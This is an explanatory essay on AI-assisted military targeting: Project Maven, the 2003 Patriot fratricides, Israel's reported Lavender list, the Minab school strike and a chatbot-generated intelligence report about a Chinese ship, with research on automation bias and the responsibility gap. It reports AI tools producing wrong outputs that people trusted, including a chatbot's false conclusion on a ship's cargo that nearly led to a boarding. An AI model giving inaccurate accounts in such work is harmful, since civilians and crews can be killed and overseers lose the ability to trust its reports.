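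In the US military, models from Project Maven search satellite images and video for objects such as vehicles. The Maven Smart System, made by the company Palantir, combines their findings with other intelligence on one screen and uses language models to summarise documents. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes how the system can also suggest targets and help staff rank them and choose weapons. In *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (Manson, 2026), a Central Command spokesman says that AI does the first screening of incoming data so that analysts can concentrate on verifying it.

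An officer at the end of this sequence may see a labelled point on a map but not the image or calculation behind the label, and may also have little time. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that Vice Admiral Whitworth, then head of the US agency for satellite intelligence, claimed Maven could make 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour. He also said that a team of 20 using it had outperformed the 2,000 people who did this work for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If 20 people had to approve 1,000 decisions an hour, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

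Armed forces have a weightier reason for secrecy than companies protecting their profits, since an enemy who understood a targeting system could hide from it or feed it false data. But they also withhold information that would help an enemy much less. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the number of US strikes Maven has aided is still classified. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the US Department of Defense has also stopped publishing its reports on weapons tests.

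Outsiders therefore depend on leaks and official inquiries. Anonymous officials may want to shift blame, and a government can decide whether to publish an inquiry into its own conduct. Both also tend to follow serious failures, so outsiders learn little from them about how many errors people catch.

### Automation bias in experiments

Automation bias is undue trust in a machine's output. It leads people to follow wrong recommendations (errors of commission) and to overlook problems because the machine raised no alarm (errors of omission).

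In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked 80 students to monitor gauges in a simulated flight and told them that the gauges were always right. Half the students also had an automated aid, which they knew was good but not perfect. Students with the aid noticed 59 per cent of the events it failed to announce, while students without it noticed 97 per cent of the same events. Students with the aid also followed its wrong recommendations about 65 per cent of the time, although the gauges contradicted them.

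Expertise does not remove the problem. In an earlier study, Mosier and colleagues gave airline pilots in a simulator a false warning of an engine fire. All the pilots who reached that stage shut the engine down, although the other instruments showed no sign of fire. Many later remembered confirming signs that had never appeared. The clinicians misled by a biased model in Jabbour's study were also working in their own field.

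In a 2007 study of a simulated targeting task, Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman found that wrong advice could do more damage when the advice was usually right. They compared software that only displayed information with software that recommended a decision. At 80 per cent reliability, wrong recommendations reduced people's accuracy more than wrong information did. At 60 per cent reliability, there was no such difference. A more reliable system makes fewer errors, but people may become worse at catching those that remain.

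Experiments on decisions to kill produced a similar result. In 2024 Colin Holbrook and colleagues briefly showed people pictures that marked targets as enemies or civilians, then asked them to identify one target and decide whether to fire. A robot then gave a randomly chosen opinion. When it disagreed, participants changed their identification more than half the time in one experiment and about two-thirds of the time in another, which sharply reduced their accuracy.

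Training may help, though perhaps not if there is only a little of it. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust the system, people with slightly more relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew more. More recently, Defense One (2026) reported that Wharton business school researchers had found that users of language models were spending less and less time checking the results.

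All these participants knew that nobody would die. Officers in a war have stronger reasons to be careful, but also less time and more pressure to agree. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov rejected a computer warning of an American missile attack, partly because it showed only five missiles and he expected a real attack to involve many more. An approver who sees only the system's own output lacks a reason for doubt that, like Petrov's, comes from outside the system.

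The number of wrong strikes that people approve is N × p × (1 − c), where N is the number of recommendations, p is the share that are wrong and c is the share of wrong ones that people reject. If 5 per cent of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and people reject 35 per cent of those, the rate in Skitka's study, about 33 wrong strikes go ahead. Software could halve p and still cause more deaths if it allowed commanders to order four times as many strikes. Albergotti makes this point about volume, though he expects automation to make each strike more precise.

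### Two allied aircraft in 2003

The best-documented military case involves Patriot, an American air defence system that tracks objects by radar and classifies them by rules that people wrote, not by a learned model. On 23 March 2003, three days after the invasion of Iraq began, a US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. On 2 April Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, and neither the British nor the US government disputes either incident.

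In findings published in 2004, the British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry concluded that Patriot had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar. The rules for recognising such missiles covered many types from around the world and were far broader than the threat from Iraq required. The battery also received no signal identifying the aircraft as friendly. The board thought the most likely reason was an electrical fault in the Tornado, but could not prove it. Much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had less information than usual from other units.

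The crew had about a minute to decide. According to the board, the army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not taught them enough about false alarms. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

In the second shooting, Patriot reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that an officer ordered the launchers into a ready state but gave no order to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. The only human approval for the shot was the earlier decision to use that mode.

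The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot was largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust the software. Allied aircraft had flown about 41,000 missions, so Patriot units had millions of chances to misclassify a friendly aircraft. With two million chances, an error rate of one in a million would produce about two such errors.

Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles during the invasion, so the two aircraft made up about 18 per cent of their engagements. People cannot simply take over from Patriot, because a ballistic missile may leave them only minutes to respond. John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who studied the shootings, has argued that people are poorly suited to watching an automatic system for long periods and then intervening within seconds. Investigators could read Patriot's rules and see why the Tornado fitted one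 of them, but the Patriot crew saw the result on a screen and could not make that check in a minute.

### Lavender's list

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine*, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, that the Israeli army had used a model called Lavender to identify members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad in Gaza. His account relied on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, who said Lavender gave almost every resident a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of belonging to an armed group, and at one point marked 37,000 people as possible targets.

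The system's developers had trained it on data about known members. One source said they had also used data about employees of Gaza's Hamas-run internal security ministry, whom he did not regard as fighters. If so, the model would have learned to find people who resembled civil servants, much as the care-management program learned to find expensive patients. The sources said the system sometimes marked police officers, militants' relatives and people who had acquired a militant's old phone.

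According to the sources, intelligence staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand, estimated that 90 per cent were correct, and then received permission to use the lists widely. One officer, whom Airwars also quotes, said he spent 20 seconds on each target and added nothing except "a stamp of approval". At that pace, one person could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. If the 10 per cent error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

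The officers said they mainly checked whether the target was a man, since they assumed a woman could not be a fighter. This check would catch the error if a militant's phone had passed to his wife, but not if it had passed to his brother.

The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It described the system in question as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people whom soldiers could attack, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. *The Guardian* then reported on a 2023 lecture in which a colonel from Israel's signals intelligence unit described a model that ranked people by their resemblance to known Hamas members. The lecture supports the claim that the army had such a technique, but the colonel also said that people made the decisions.

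Both sides describe a system that combines intelligence about individuals, and both say a person approves an attack before it happens. They disagree about how the officers interpreted the system's output and how much the officers checked it. Outsiders have not been able to examine the list, so the only evidence for the error rate and the 20 seconds is what the sources said.

### A school in Minab

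On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) puts the toll at more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. In April, Minab's prosecutor gave a final count of 156 dead, 120 of them pupils (DeCamp, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, 2026). Iranian officials had earlier claimed between 168 and 180 deaths (Fox News, *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*, 2026). The US government had not confirmed any of these numbers.

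The accounts largely agree on how the error began. The school's land was once part of a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images show that walls and entrances separated the school from the base by 2017, and that it had painted walls and a football pitch by 2018. The US military's main intelligence database still listed the site as military. According to the Los Angeles Times, one analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to that database.

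AI's role is disputed. Former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign told Albergotti in March that human analysts were to blame. Albergotti thought AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because an internet search or a closer comparison of images could have revealed the school. But in September, officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation said that some Central Command staff had relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for finding deficiencies in the intelligence and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

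Sources also disagree about which list the site was on. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes an AI-generated target list, whereas Albergotti's sources thought the compound had probably been on a list that people had compiled over decades. The two accounts may be compatible. According to the officials, the site entered Maven with its old military label, along with many other sites, and came out as a recommended target for the first day.

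If the March and September accounts are both right, people made the original error and automation bias helped it go unnoticed. The staff's failure to catch it would be an error of omission, since they took the lack of a warning as a sign that the record was sound. This failure did not require a neural network that was difficult to interpret. The staff needed to know what the software checked, and they could have found out by entering a record they knew was outdated and seeing whether a warning appeared.

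Additional reviewers offer less protection against errors when they all work from the same database entry. Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews traditionally all take part in a strike. If six people each had an independent, even chance of noticing an error, all six would miss it only once in 64 cases, but reviewers who share an entry do not have independent chances. For example, a lawyer relying on that entry can correctly conclude that a naval compound is a lawful target without discovering that the building is a school.

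They were also working fast. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Maven had cut the time needed to work on target lists from hours to several minutes. The Pentagon had cut its teams for preventing civilian harm by about 90 per cent, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Reviewing 1,000 targets for half an hour each would have taken ten people 50 hours each, or one person more than 12 working weeks. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site, though the officials could not say whether a review would have identified a problem.

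Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work said it had already found anomalies. This supports Albergotti's view that software can catch some human errors. The function could also give staff more reason to rely on Maven, making them less likely to check for the errors it still misses.

The United States has published no finding on the cause of the Minab school strike. Officials say its investigation has been all but complete for months, but a Pentagon official said in mid-October that it was ongoing and there was nothing to announce, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The latest public finding from an official body came in September, when a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had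 committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, as Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports. The finding is not binding. A White House spokeswoman dismissed it and said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

### A report about a Chinese ship

During the same war, an intelligence report circulated across the US military with the claim that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for nuclear weapons. The only original account of what followed is *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), which CNN published on 18 September and which is based on four anonymous sources. Many other outlets repeated the story without adding independent evidence.

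An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* reports, citing CNN, that the chatbot combined public information with intercepted communications and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to write this up as a standard intelligence report. CNN could not establish what the cargo was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

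The analyst had the first chance to catch the error and missed it. Later readers had fewer clues because, as The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* points out, the result was formatted like any other intelligence report. An officer familiar with such reports would normally assume that an analyst had weighed the evidence and written the conclusion. By putting the chatbot's answer in that format, the analyst gave readers a reason to trust it without adding any evidence about the cargo.

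Commanders began preparing to stop the ship. Two sources said military aircraft were already in the air, and two said armed personnel were getting ready to board. Shortly before the operation was due to start, officials looked more closely at the intelligence, learned that a chatbot had produced the conclusion, and found that the conclusion was wrong. They called off the operation.

People caught this error by going back to the evidence. They had time because a ship moves slowly and a boarding party takes time to prepare. A Patriot crew with only a minute to decide could not have done the same. One of CNN's sources said similar fabrications had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community, but nobody has published a count, so this case cannot show how often officials find them in time.

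According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), the Pentagon and the regional special operations command did not respond to CNN, and Central Command did not immediately respond to a request from the news agency AFP. Nobody in those reports denies the account on the record, but the lack of a denial does not confirm it.

### A strike with no record of the software

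Investigators of the ship report could establish that the analyst had used a chatbot, but in another case the US military said it could not tell whether AI had played any part. US aircraft attacked sites in Iraq and Syria on the night of 2 February 2024. Bloomberg's *US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes* reported that month that machine learning had helped to narrow down targets for more than 85 strikes, according to Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer. One strike killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student in Iraq who was standing a few metres from a parked car. The military later accepted that it had killed a civilian and sent his family a letter of condolence.

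Airwars and the *Independent* asked whether AI had caused the error. A spokesman first said that there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", then that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of those Moore had described. Airwars presents the second answer as an admission about specific strikes in general, but the words it quotes concern only the strike that killed al-Rawi. The two answers are hard to reconcile. If an investigation could not tell whether an AI tool had contributed to a target, it would find no indication of AI use even if the tool had contributed.

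Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US assessments of civilian harm and reports that none has examined the technology used in choosing the target. The assessments mainly address whether civilians were harmed. Investigating the software would require records saved at the time.

| Record | What an investigator could do with it |
|---|---|
| Version and settings of the model | Run the same calculation again |
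| Data the model received | Change one item and see whether the output changes |
| Recommendations and warnings on the screen | Tell a wrong recommendation from a missing alarm |
| Time of approval and other evidence consulted | Find out whether the approver checked anything else |
| Other decisions that used the same output | Look for more strikes with the same fault |

Without the first two records, nobody could recreate the calculation that needs explaining, so even a perfect method for interpreting neural networks would be useless. A fault that affected 50 strikes could also look like 50 unrelated accidents if the last record were missing.

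Missing records also prevent the comparison between machines and people that London and others recommend. Suppose 6 per cent of 500 strikes with AI harm civilians, compared with 3 per cent of 500 strikes without it. If the records mislabel 30 per cent of each group, the apparent rates become 5.1 and 3.9 per cent, and most of the difference disappears. If the records omit the use of AI, only the overall rate of 4.5 per cent can be calculated. Shabibi reports that civilian harm from US operations in Somalia rose after Maven was introduced there in December 2017. Outsiders cannot separate Maven's effect from other changes in the campaign without knowing which strikes it aided.

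The military can label AI-generated intelligence. Whitworth said in 2025 that his agency used AI so routinely that it had created a standard notice for such work. If the report about the Chinese ship had carried a similar notice, its readers would have known to check the source before any aircraft took off.

### Who answers for the error

In a 2004 paper, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". In his view, people are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about its behaviour and have enough control over it. The maker of an ordinary machine can predict what it will do, and its operator takes over responsibility by using it according to the manual. When a machine changes its own behaviour through learning, neither the maker nor the operator may be able to predict a particular action. Matthias concluded that it would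 then be unjust to blame them, and that society must either do without such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm the machines do.

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, worries that people will blame the wrong person when an automated system fails. She uses the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's version, the nearest operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. Public accounts concentrated on the pilots' errors, although years of automation had given them little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

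Human approval can make people responsible for errors they are unable to catch. An officer who has 20 seconds to confirm a name is formally in control, so an army can hold him responsible, but he may have no way to tell a right name from a wrong one. The Patriot crew fired on the Tornado, but other people had written the classification rules, designed the crew's training and sent the crew to war before its communications equipment arrived.

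Those who reject the responsibility gap look at these earlier decisions. Marcus Schulzke argued in 2013 that responsibility for autonomous weapons belongs to everyone who shapes their use, especially the commanders who decide when and under what limits to deploy them. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed the same year that a senior person formally accept responsibility in advance for whatever a weapon does, even if they cannot foresee it.

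The case for holding commanders responsible is strongest when they know the error rate. If *+972*'s sources are right, whoever allowed officers to rely on Lavender after the sample check could expect about one in ten names to be wrong, but could not know which. Matthias's condition for responsibility is knowledge of the machine's behaviour. A commander who knows the error rate, and sets the threshold for the list and the time for each check, knows enough to be held responsible for the expected number of deaths.

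His argument is stronger when nobody anticipated the kind of error that occurred. Even then, a commander can be at fault for failing to check. The UN mission did not need to determine how Maven worked to conclude that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target in Minab. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Jack Shanahan, the first director of Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. On this view, the people most responsible for Minab would include those who set the pace of the attack and cut the teams that might have reviewed the site, as well as the staff who trusted the software.

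The supplier still bears some responsibility. Palantir can fairly say that the government controls the data it enters, but people familiar with its contracts told the Los Angeles Times that users often understand such tools differently from the contract's terms. If a supplier knows that its customers expect a warning the software does not give, it can tell them.

These arguments establish who ought to answer for decisions, but outsiders cannot hold anyone to account for decisions they cannot see. The letter to al-Rawi's family did not mention how he died or who would answer for his death. A House of Representatives committee has proposed a law that would require the Pentagon to give the committee the final report on Minab within 30 days of its completion, according to The Straits Times. The 30 days would not start until the investigation is complete, and the Pentagon still describes it as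 ongoing.
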